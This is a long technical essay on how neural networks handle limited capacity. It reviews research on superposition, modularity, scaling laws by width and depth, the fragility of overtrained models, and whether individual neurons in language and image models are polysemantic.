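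Links are not scarce either. Because all MLP neurons share the vector *h*, any neuron can influence every neuron in later layers. In the digit experiment's terms, *p* is 1. The scarce resource is room in the vector. In Hoffmann and colleagues' 73-million-parameter model, the neurons of two successive MLP layers form about 6.6 million pairs, but their signals all pass through the same 640 numbers. This limits how many signals can pass without interference, whether or not they concern the same subject.

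Standard training doesn't penalize connections in the way that produced blocks in these experiments. Weight decay works roughly like a penalty on the squares of the weights, a type of penalty that led to less specialization. Researchers have trained language models with sparse weights, but they had to impose the sparsity.

A shortage of parameters may even have the opposite effect to a penalty on connections. In the evolved networks, leaving out a connection improved a network's score. In a language model with a fixed number of parameters, leaving a weight at zero doesn't reduce the parameter count, and the weight could have stored something useful. A model that is short of parameters is therefore under strong pressure to use all its connections, including those between parts that could otherwise have separated.

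Language has separable parts to some extent, since knowing about acids doesn't help with the French subjunctive. But many subjects use the same skills, and networks that learn several tasks at once often divide by shared skill. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes networks in which all tasks that required remembering a position on a circle used the same mechanism. When activations could not be negative, particular clusters of neurons carried out such mechanisms. These clusters were modules that each served several tasks, and damaging one harmed the tasks that used it.

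Networks may not specialize even when tasks are completely separable, unless some other pressure pushes them to. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels developed neurons that mixed the two, unless an extra loss term kept two groups of neurons independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, trained networks to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region it was. The networks used separate neurons for the two answers only when the loss penalized activity and weights.

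The condition about the number of neurons is the easiest to confuse with a shortage of parameters. In the digit experiment with shared inputs, each block was too small to do the task alone, but the two were large enough together, so dividing the task between them worked. A language model that is too small as a whole for its data has no spare block to take over some of the work.

Other conditions may also lead to specialization. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, none of which had the special constraints described here. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect on the model's answers and selected the top 0.1%.

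On average, two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons, and two from different areas shared 3.0%. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from an altered version of the problem. This reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks from the same area and by 2.5% on tasks from different areas. The neurons for language tasks were especially selective. Replacing their activations reduced accuracy by 20.4% within the area and by less than 0.5% outside it.

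This passes a removal test, at least for the most important neurons, so large dense transformers can develop something like modules without scarce links or a connection cost. The test doesn't show that a shortage of parameters caused these modules. The much smaller GPT-2 had only a broad division between language and everything else, but it could not do the reasoning tasks, so we can't tell whether its size affected how it would have organized those tasks.

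### Why one kind of scarcity mixes and another separates

The toy models packed features together, while the digit networks divided the work among their parts. These look like opposite responses to scarcity, but two differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Toy models of superposition | Digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Dimensions, which any feature can use | Links between two blocks, or neurons in each block |
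| How often two features or jobs are needed at once | Rarely, when features are sparse | On every input |
| Outcome | Unrelated features overlap | Each block concentrates on one digit |

These differences may reconcile the two accounts, but this is an inference that neither Elhage and colleagues nor Béna and Goodman tested. Overlap adds little loss only if the overlapping features seldom occur together. In the digit task, the network must recognize both digits every time, so any interference between the two jobs would cause errors on every input. For two features that are always active, the formulas from the two-feature example give a loss of 1/3 for storing them in opposite directions. The loss is only 1/12 for either dropping one feature or giving both the same direction, so sharing has no advantage. Most pairs of features in text, by contrast, seldom occur together, so a language model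 can overlap them with little added loss.

The same reasoning also predicts which features of the digit task should overlap. The feature "the first digit is a 3" is active on about a tenth of inputs. It never occurs with "the first digit is a 7", but occurs with "the second digit is a 7" on about one input in a hundred. A network that packed these features to avoid interference would therefore overlap those of the same digit first, which is compatible with one block per digit. In text, features from the same subject tend to occur together, so the same rule favors overlap between features from different subjects. Whether packing works for or against modules would then depend on which features occur together.

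If this is right, a language model should keep apart jobs it needs to do at the same time. Grammar is an obvious candidate, since almost every sentence requires it, whatever the subject. The high selectivity of the language neurons fits this prediction. Han and colleagues propose a similar explanation for all four areas. The end of a detective novel, they suggest, can require several kinds of reasoning at once, and separate neurons would keep these from interfering. They did not test this explanation, and their models could have separated the areas for other reasons.

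Even when a network has neurons to spare, how often things occur together can determine whether neurons mix them. Dorrell and colleagues proved this for a simple linear network whose neurons cannot have negative activity. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero, and one neuron carries their sum. A constant must be added to keep the neuron's activity from going negative, and energy use increases with the square of that constant. If both variables can be −1 at once, the constant must be 2, which uses 4 units of energy. Two separate neurons need a constant of 1 each and use 2 units in total, so separating the variables uses less energy. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the shared neuron uses only 1.44 units, so mixing uses less. In one of their experiments, removing a single data point turned separate neurons into mixed ones.

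However, this result also limits the reconciliation. It depends on whether both variables are at their lowest values together, and a sparse feature is at its lowest when it is absent. Two rare features are absent together on most inputs, and the theory gives independent features separate neurons. Rarity means that mixing features does little harm, but a network will only mix them if there is also pressure to use fewer neurons.

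Features that occur together don't always need to be kept apart. In the word experiments by Prieto and colleagues, overlap between related words such as "December" and "Christmas" helped the network recover both. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, whereas in Béna and Goodman's basic digit task, one digit is almost no help in predicting the other. When Béna and Goodman made the digits predict each other, the blocks stopped specializing. Both results suggest that separation helps when a network needs two things at once and cannot infer one from the other.

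A direct test would be to train two-block networks on inputs that usually contain only one of the two digits, while keeping the number of neurons and links fixed. If the reconciliation is correct, small blocks should specialize less as the digits appear together less often, because the same neurons could then recognize either digit with little risk of confusing the two.

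## How tightly language models pack features, by width and length of training

Toy networks with fewer dimensions than features drop some features and overlap others. Nobody can list a language model's features to see whether it drops or overlaps them, so Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this indirectly in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They worked out how loss should fall with width in each case, then checked which pattern real models follow.

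### Two ways for loss to fall with width

The experiments used Elhage and colleagues' toy model but made some features much more common than others. The *i*-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to 1/*i*^*a*, so a larger exponent *a* meant a more uneven distribution. Token frequencies in ordinary text follow this kind of power law with *a* close to 1. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 2, and in most experiments an average of one feature was active per input. The networks had 1,000 or 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

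The team used weight decay to control superposition, so that they could compare networks that overlap features with networks that drop some of them, on the same data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature's vector a little at each training step. For a rare feature, the benefit of being represented is too small to offset this, so its vector shrinks almost to zero. The team also used a reversed version that pulls the length of every vector toward 1, which keeps rare features represented. A network trained with ordinary decay represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions (weak superposition), while one trained with the reversed version represented all the features, using overlapping directions (strong superposition).

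The loss under weak superposition is easy to calculate. If the network reproduces the *m* most common features perfectly and outputs zero for the others, the loss is

*L* = (4/3) Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₘ₎ *p*ᵢ

because 4/3 is the average square of a random number between 0 and 2. For *a* above 1 and many more features than dimensions, this sum is roughly proportional to 1/*m*^(*a*−1). At *a* = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

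Under strong superposition, doubling the width roughly halved the loss, almost regardless of how feature frequencies were distributed. The fitted exponent was 1.0 ± 0.1 when frequencies followed the power law with *a* = 1.2, 1.01 ± 0.05 when they fell exponentially, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses.

The exponent changed only when feature frequencies were very uneven. About *m*²/2 directions can overlap only slightly with one another, and any further features have to overlap more. When *a* was above 1.5, the exponent rose to about 2(*a* − 1), which is the rate at which the total frequency of those further features falls as the width grows. Liu and colleagues found this rule in their experiments and can explain its two extremes, but they have not derived it.

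| Frequency exponent *a* | Expected loss exponent, weak superposition | Expected loss exponent, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | close to 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An exponent near 1 is therefore evidence of strong superposition only if we know that the feature frequencies are not too uneven. Weak superposition with *a* close to 2 would give about the same exponent.

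### Why the loss is proportional to 1/*m*

The exponent of 1 comes from geometry. Suppose that *d* vectors of length 1 share *m* dimensions, and let σ₁, …, σₘ be the singular values of the matrix *W* that contains them. These measure how far the vectors as a group extend in each of *m* perpendicular directions. The squares σₖ² add up to *d*, and the squared overlaps of all pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to Σσₖ⁴. With the total of the squares fixed, this sum is smallest when all the singular values are equal, and it is then *d*²/*m*. Subtracting the *d* overlaps of vectors with themselves and dividing by the *d*(*d* − 1) remaining pairs gives

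average squared overlap ≥ (*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))

When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the right-hand side is close to 1/*m*, so a typical overlap is about √(1/*m*).

The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each token has its own direction, the average squared overlap between directions is at least 0.00128, and a typical overlap is about 0.036, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Any two tokens can therefore be almost at right angles, even with 65 tokens per dimension. In the largest GPT-2, which has a width of 1,600, the minimum average squared overlap is 0.00061, a little less than half.

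Without a ReLU and a bias, these overlaps would cause more error than ignoring the features altogether. When one token's feature is active with strength 1 in the smaller model, it causes an error of about 0.036 in the reading of each of the other 50,256 features. The squares of these errors add up to 64, whereas ignoring the feature would give a squared error of 1. A bias of −0.15, about four times the typical overlap, pushes nearly all the false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. It also lowers the true reading by 0.15, which adds a squared error of 0.0225. If the model were four times as wide, the overlaps would be half as large, a bias of −0.075 would be enough, and this squared error would fall to a quarter. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/*m*, like the squared overlaps.

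Guo and colleagues derived a formula for this when features are equally common and all of them are represented. If *s* features are active on average and the strength of an active feature has variance σ², the total loss is approximately

*L* ≈ 2σ²*s*² ln(*d*/*s*) / *m*

If the network dropped every feature, its loss would be proportional to *s*, whatever its width. Representing every feature gives a lower loss only above a width of the order of *s* ln(*d*/*s*). Below that width, the loss falls only slowly as the network gets wider.

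### Overlaps and losses in four model families

A language model ends with an output matrix, which turns the final vector *h* into a score for every token. The matrix has one row of *m* numbers per token, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with *h*. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They examined the output matrices of GPT-2, OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

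There are far more tokens than dimensions, yet none of the rows had a length near zero, so the team concluded that all these models are in strong superposition. After scaling the rows to length 1, they found the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/*m*, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

Next they measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

*L* = *C*/*m*^α + a constant

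with one *C* and one α for all the models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The toy model uses squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that when overlaps are small, the part of the cross-entropy that depends on width is also proportional to the squared overlaps.

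For the Chinchilla models, the exponent relating loss to width was inferred from published figures. The loss falls with the number of parameters *N* as 1/*N*^0.35, and in those models *N* grows with the width *m* as *m*^2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

### Other explanations for the exponent

Both exponents are close to the prediction, but they don't rule out other explanations. The Chinchilla figure of 0.88 is the known parameter exponent converted to width, and the conversion depends on how the designers increased width and depth together. Any theory that explains why the loss falls as 1/*N*^0.35 therefore explains 0.88 equally well, including the earlier theory that a model stores the most common facts without overlap.

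The 1/*m* pattern in the overlaps is also weak evidence. The average squared overlap of random directions is exactly 1/*m*, so an output matrix of random numbers would show the same pattern. The measurement shows that the rows are spread widely over the available dimensions, but not whether training arranged them to reduce interference.

A more basic problem is that the team used tokens in place of features. A model that predicts 50,000 tokens with a width of 768 must overlap their rows in the output matrix. It can't drop a rare token by setting its row to zero, because the token's score would then always be zero, and the score needs to be low in most contexts. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why language models end up in strong superposition. But a model can ignore a feature such as the past historic tense or an obscure chemical compound, and the output matrix doesn't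 show whether it does.

Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1. With that exponent, loss would hardly fall with width under weak superposition, so strong superposition fits much better. But if the features that matter are more abstract than tokens, their frequencies could be much more uneven, and nobody has measured them.

Liu and colleagues did not study why language models would be in strong superposition, which ordinary weight decay can prevent in their toy model. The threshold that Guo and colleagues found may help explain why. If a passage activates 100 of a million features, *s* ln(*d*/*s*) is about 920. Hoffmann and colleagues' 73-million-parameter model, which is 640 wide, might then be too narrow to represent all the features, while their 6.8-billion-parameter model, at 3,584, would be more than wide enough. These feature counts are only an illustration, and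 very uneven frequencies would raise the threshold. Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. When the width fell below a value that follows the same formula, the narrow models' loss leveled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features.

### Width and depth

Larger models usually have more layers as well as a greater width, so a fit to width alone mixes the two effects. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate them with the formula

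*L* = *L*₀ + *c*_D/*D*^(1/3) + *c*_m/*m* + *c*_ℓ/ℓ

where *D* is the number of training tokens and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the width term to interference and the depth term to errors that average out over many similar layers. With the exponents fixed in advance, the formula fitted the losses of the Chinchilla models well. It also fitted Pythia, although only six models there were large enough to use for the width and depth terms.

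A model of width *m* with ℓ layers has roughly 12*m*²ℓ parameters, so making it 1% wider takes as many parameters as adding 2% more layers. In a model of the best shape, both changes reduce the loss equally, so the width term in the loss is twice the depth term. At the compute optimum, the terms for data, width and depth are in the ratio 3:2:1. If interference causes the width term, it accounts for a third of the reducible loss.

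For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the parameter term was earlier estimated at 85% of the reducible loss. Combining that estimate with this ratio puts interference at well over half of the model's reducible loss. This result is rough because the two formulas have different exponents. Longer training raises interference's share only by shrinking the data term, and doesn't make the interference itself worse.

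Liu and Gore acknowledge that most theories derive the exponents from power laws in the data instead of from interference. One such theory uses the statistics of language to predict that loss falls as the number of tokens grows, with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. That range matches early training, but the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. The two kinds of theory may therefore describe different stages of training.

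The evidence on the best balance between width and depth is less favorable to the interference account. Liu and Gore's formula implies that width and depth should both grow as the cube root of the parameter count. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 254 small transformers of many shapes, with 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. The best number of layers rose from 6 at the smallest budget to 40 at the largest. According to their fit, the best depth grew as the budget to the power 0.46 and the best width as the budget to the power 0.27. Within this range, the best depth therefore grew faster, and the best width more slowly, than the interference account suggests.

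Sun and colleagues also looked for overlap in the whole network instead of in one matrix. They measured how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input and how similar the responses to different inputs are, then combined these into a single number, *F*. A high *F* means strong or overlapping responses. Among models with the same budget, *F* and the loss had a correlation of at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upward, but were not correlated at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters.

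They call this overlap gradient superposition, but *F* doesn't count features, and it can rise just because the responses get stronger. It also predicted the best models' validation loss slightly less well than the parameter budget alone did. Their models read text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 256, so a model at least 256 wide can give every token a separate direction. If the loss of such models still fell as 1/*m*, crowding among tokens could not be the reason. The experiment therefore extends the question from the output matrix to the whole network, but it doesn't measure how tightly features are packed there.

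### Learning many features at once

A network's width is fixed during training, so training length can only affect packing through which features the network learns and how accurately it represents them. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the order in which a toy network learns its 1,024 features. As before, the frequency of feature *i* was proportional to 1/*i*^*a*. The network had to multiply each feature by a number proportional to 1/*i*^*b*, so the more common features also mattered more.

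When the network had a dimension for every feature, it learned each one separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. After 1,000 units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate), it had learned about 400 features, and the rest were almost untouched. The loss is then mostly due to the rare features still waiting, and it falls with training time *t* as

*L* ∝ 1/*t*^((*a* + 2*b* − 1)/*a*)

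With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0, the exponent is 0.09, and halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training.

The team imposed superposition by compressing the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions with a fixed random projection and adding a ReLU and biases to the output. The exponent was now close to 1 for all *a* and *b*, so the loss roughly halved each time the training time doubled. The projection mixes common and rare features in every dimension, so the network can't finish learning the common ones first. It learned all 1,024 in parallel, each with some error.

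This advantage is temporary because the compressed network's loss eventually plateaus, while the full-width network can keep improving toward zero loss. The plateau loss fell with width as 1/*m*^1.30, a little faster than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. An overtrained language model's loss may similarly depend mostly on its width and hardly on further training.

Loss falls more slowly with training time in language models than in the toy model. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary, they found values of 0.31 to 0.37 for four Pythia models, far below the toy model's 1. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, which the toy model lacks. Chen and colleagues can't explain why their exponent is 1. Their main experiment also doesn't test whether longer training leads a network to pack in more features, because they imposed the superposition from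 the start. When they repeated it with a projection that the network could learn, the exponent stayed between 0.99 and 1.08.

### From stored examples to stored features

The amount of training data can change what a network stores in its limited space. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on fixed sets of examples instead of an unlimited supply. The data had 10,000 features, each active in 0.1% of examples, and the network had two dimensions.

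When the network was trained on a small set of examples, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the vectors *h* for the individual examples formed a regular polygon. The network had stored the examples in superposition instead of the features. With more than about 5,000 examples, it represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With intermediate amounts of data, it stored neither examples nor features cleanly, and its loss on new examples was higher than with either less or more data.

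Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same stages but a different threshold, about 20,000 examples. However rare he made the features, networks switched to storing them once the training set contained each one about ten times. This makes sense because a network can separate a feature from the examples that contain it only after training on it in several combinations. The pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

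If a similar threshold applied to language models, overtraining would make many more features available for a model to learn. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter is trained on 160 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 16 billion tokens appears ten times. With 15 trillion tokens, features 94 times rarer would also appear ten times. More features would then compete for directions in a model of the same width. However, the model might not learn the rarer features at all, just as Gu and colleagues' small models failed to learn rare biographies even after training on each of them thousands of times.

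Repeated text could also reduce the capacity left for features. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network represented it in place of one of the five features. When more than five examples were repeated this way, the network represented five of them and no features. Training on the same text several times to reach a high token count might therefore fill part of a language model with specific passages instead of general features.

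Two dimensions for 10,000 features is a far greater shortage than any language model faces. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 features. Even with 40,000 training examples, the network's error on new examples was 0.9932, slightly worse than the 0.9924 from ignoring the input and always guessing the average. The change from examples to features is clear in the geometry, but at this size the features hardly help the network.

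### Following one model through training

The most direct test would be to train models of the same width on different numbers of tokens and compare how tightly they pack their features. A suitable measure is Shi and colleagues' packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover within a fixed error. Researchers do not seem to have made this comparison in language models. The closest substitute is to study checkpoints, which are versions of a single model saved at different points in its training.

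*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the features of one model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Of the 100 features that most affected the model's behavior, many mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of those points. The model performed equally well on the task at both points, so its features kept changing after its scores had leveled off. Between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, more abstract features for grammatical roles replaced features tied to particular tokens. Researchers choose the length of a crosscoder's list in advance, so the list can show which features appear and disappear but not how many the model has in total.

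In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tracked the output matrix of the Pythia models, which were all trained on about 300 billion tokens (about 1,900 per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model). In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell for most of training and then rose. Their final checkpoints were on average 8% worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to larger models. The 160-million-parameter model answered 79.6% of the questions in a science test correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

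Over the same period, the singular values of the small models' output matrices became more and more equal. Equal singular values minimize the total squared overlap, so the small models were spreading their token directions more evenly over the available dimensions. This is the closest thing to a measurement of tighter packing during overtraining. Then, roughly when performance fell, one singular value suddenly grew much larger than the rest, making the spread less even. The matrices of larger models changed much less. In the smallest models, the final vectors *h* for different texts also began to point in similar directions, which leaves part of the width unused.

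Godey and colleagues explain the decline without referring to superposition. The ideal scores form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model of width *m* can produce only tables of rank *m* or less, so it can't match an ideal table of higher rank even if its vectors *h* are perfect. To test how much this matters, the team replaced the output matrices of larger trained models with ones of limited rank. Performance suffered noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. In simple tables built from four-word contexts, they could halve the error with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, but needed 10,000 to 15,000 to make it negligible.

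A limit on rank is still a shortage of width, so this explanation and superposition have the same cause. But neither explains why the loss rose. The model had better weights earlier in training and could have kept them, so limited capacity could make the loss level off but not rise. Something about the training process must have moved the model away from those weights.

### Fragile weights after long training

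If longer training packs features more tightly, overtrained models might be more fragile, because a small change in the weights could make many features interfere. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found such fragility in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the model (trained them further on a small, specialized dataset) to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3 percentage points worse on a test of instruction following and about 2 points worse on standard benchmarks, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion.

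OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. They had seen about 430 tokens per parameter by then, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so a shortage of parameters could explain the smaller model's decline. But the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, also falls during a run, so the later public checkpoints had a lower rate as well as more data.

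To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. With enough noise, the longest-trained models became worse than models that had trained for less time, even though they had been better before the noise was added. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

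Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, also changes the weights slightly. It might therefore harm overtrained models more than others, although rounding errors differ from random noise and Springer and colleagues did not test them.

These experiments did not measure how much the models' features overlap, and fragility can arise without superposition. Springer and colleagues reproduced the fragility in a mathematical analysis of a linear model that learns its features one after another. A linear network gains nothing by overlapping features, so this model's growing sensitivity must come from how many features it has learned rather than how tightly it packs them.

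## What neurons do in small and large networks

Researchers can study a small model's neurons directly to see whether they mix unrelated features. A model has a fixed set of neurons, and researchers can record each one's activity or switch it off. The earlier evidence doesn't show whether this mixing happens, because the overlaps in an output matrix are between tokens and the fragility of overtrained models is a property of their weights.

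### Probing seven sizes of one model

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, the tense of a verb or a person's occupation. For each feature, they trained probes that could use at most *k* neurons, with *k* going from 256 down to 1. If one neuron detects a feature nearly as well as 256 do, the feature may have a neuron of its own.

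The seven Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 4,300 training tokens per parameter and the largest had 43. Comparing them by size therefore also means comparing a severe shortage of parameters with a much milder one.

The clearest signs of mixing were in the early layers. The team looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. Many single neurons seemed perfect at first, firing, for example, on "prime factors" but not on "prime" or "factors" with other neighbors. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a larger sample of text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning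 with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at the strongest responses would have thought the neuron detected a German word fragment.

A model can still tell such phrases apart by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer each fired on "social security" and a different set of other phrases, but the sum of their activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two of these features are never active together and their overlap causes very little interference. In an idealized version of this scheme, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mostly in the first quarter of the MLP layers.

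This is good evidence that language models pack unrelated features into neurons, but weaker evidence about whether a shortage of parameters is the cause. A given number of neurons could detect compound words almost equally well in models of every size, although the largest model had about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. Text contains so many common phrases that even the largest model may have had far too few neurons for them.

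In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose only function seemed to be detecting the context. One fired on French text, another on patents, and a third on code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fired on the word "return" in Go but not in the other languages that use it. When the team set a context neuron's activation to zero, the loss rose in that context and hardly changed elsewhere.

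Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller in the largest model, which had about 40 times as many neurons. The large model might have divided French into narrower features with a neuron each, or it might have had several neurons doing the same thing. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

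A random sample of text cannot prove that a neuron has only one function, because an unrelated second function could be too rare to appear in the sample. The French neuron also fired on French names in English text, but this is a reasonable extension of its main function.

The effect of model size varied by feature. Some facts about people, and some contexts, had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Other features, such as parts of speech, looked much the same at every size. A few seemed to split as models grew. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online. A probe limited to one neuron would then do worse on the large model, even though that model's neurons are more precise.

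The Pythia models therefore show signs of more than one response to a shortage of parameters. The results for compound words suggest packing, and those for capital letters suggest that small models use coarser features. Some facts had their own neuron only in larger models. Smaller models may have either packed these facts or dropped them, because a probe that fails with one neuron may succeed with ten.

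### Coarser concepts instead of mixtures

Cammarata thinks that the capital-letter result holds generally and that researchers misread the evidence for packing, some of which was his own. He and Chris Olah had studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, and found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. One of the network's neurons became a standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

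When Cammarata re-examined this neuron, he concluded that it detects a sharp V shape. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, it also fires on fox faces and on rising flames or jets of water, while rounded shapes suppress it. He withdrew another famous example, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had supposed that the network stored the car signal in an unused combination of those neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

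He blames InceptionV1's confusing last layer on its architecture and on weak tools for examining it. With newer design features, such as connections that let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The new network had the same number of parameters and the same training data as the old one. If that is right, a shortage of parameters can't explain why the old neurons looked so mixed.

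Cammarata next ran the experiment most directly relevant to a shortage of parameters. He trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The small networks had coarse neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had several neurons for specific kinds. DeepTech深科技 describes a more severe test, in which he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Separate neurons had detected curves at particular angles before the cut, but the remaining 10 responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops.

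Both accounts of what a parameter shortage does expect a neuron in a small network to respond to more kinds of input, but they disagree about which kinds will share a neuron. If the network groups features only to avoid interference, a neuron could respond to vans and broccoli, which seldom appear in the same picture. If it merges similar features into coarser ones, the neuron responds to vans and sports cars.

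Most of the toy models could not have shown coarsening, because their features were independent, with nothing in common to generalize over. Elhage and colleagues saw networks merge features that always occurred together. But vans and sports cars seldom appear in the same picture, so the formulas for the two-feature example predict that a toy network would represent them in opposite directions instead of merging them. The toy network receives each feature as an input, while an image network has to detect a van from pixels. Vans and sports cars both have wheels and windows, so one detector for cars in general takes fewer weights than two separate ones. That could explain why a real network merges features that the toy model would keep apart, though nobody has tested this.

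The main limit of the size experiment is that it used image networks. A classifier like InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, many of them related, such as breeds of dog. Language has far more arbitrary content. No sensible broader concept covers "social security" and "prime factors" but leaves out other phrases, so a language model without enough neurons for its phrases can't merge them into broader concepts as an image network can. It has to drop some phrases or pack them into shared neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues found such packing in early layers.

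InceptionV1 itself also provides contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper found several curve detectors that no single neuron represented, and found that some previously uninterpretable neurons helped represent interpretable features. The layers therefore seem to hold more features than can be found by examining neurons one at a time. The missing curve detectors are a mild case of this, however, because a curve at an in-between angle could activate two neighboring curve neurons, which would be a mixture of related features.

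### Recursive generalization and the 90% estimate

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step follows naturally from the one before.

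A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, so a neuron's final responses are weak evidence for this explanation. The order in which those responses appeared during training is better evidence. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop this way, including the least legible ones he could find in the original InceptionV1, and that their responses spread to reasonably related concepts.

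For language models, he gives an estimate based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In recent models, each neuron passes one weighted sum through a smoothed ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He counts these two signs, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

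The exact share depends on the counting rules. If weak activity counts, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata also found that apparent extra functions could be errors by the tool. Some of the Titanic neuron's unrelated responses occurred because it was predicting the word "boat", and the tool had looked only at the preceding text. For strong activity, he thinks closer to 97% of poles are free of arbitrary mixtures, but this estimate comes from small samples.

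Counting by pole can miss one kind of superposition. If a neuron's positive pole responded to French and its negative pole to chemistry, the audit would record two poles with one job each, even though the neuron serves two unrelated features in opposite directions. This arrangement was the first to appear in the toy networks when they ran out of room. If 90% of poles had one main job and the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, but those two jobs could be unrelated.

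The figure also can't show an effect of size. OpenAI earlier managed to explain only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons, but as DeepTech深科技 points out, the two studies differ in their models, tools and standards. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, which suggests that how clean neurons are doesn't depend much on size among large models. These results don't establish what happens in small models.

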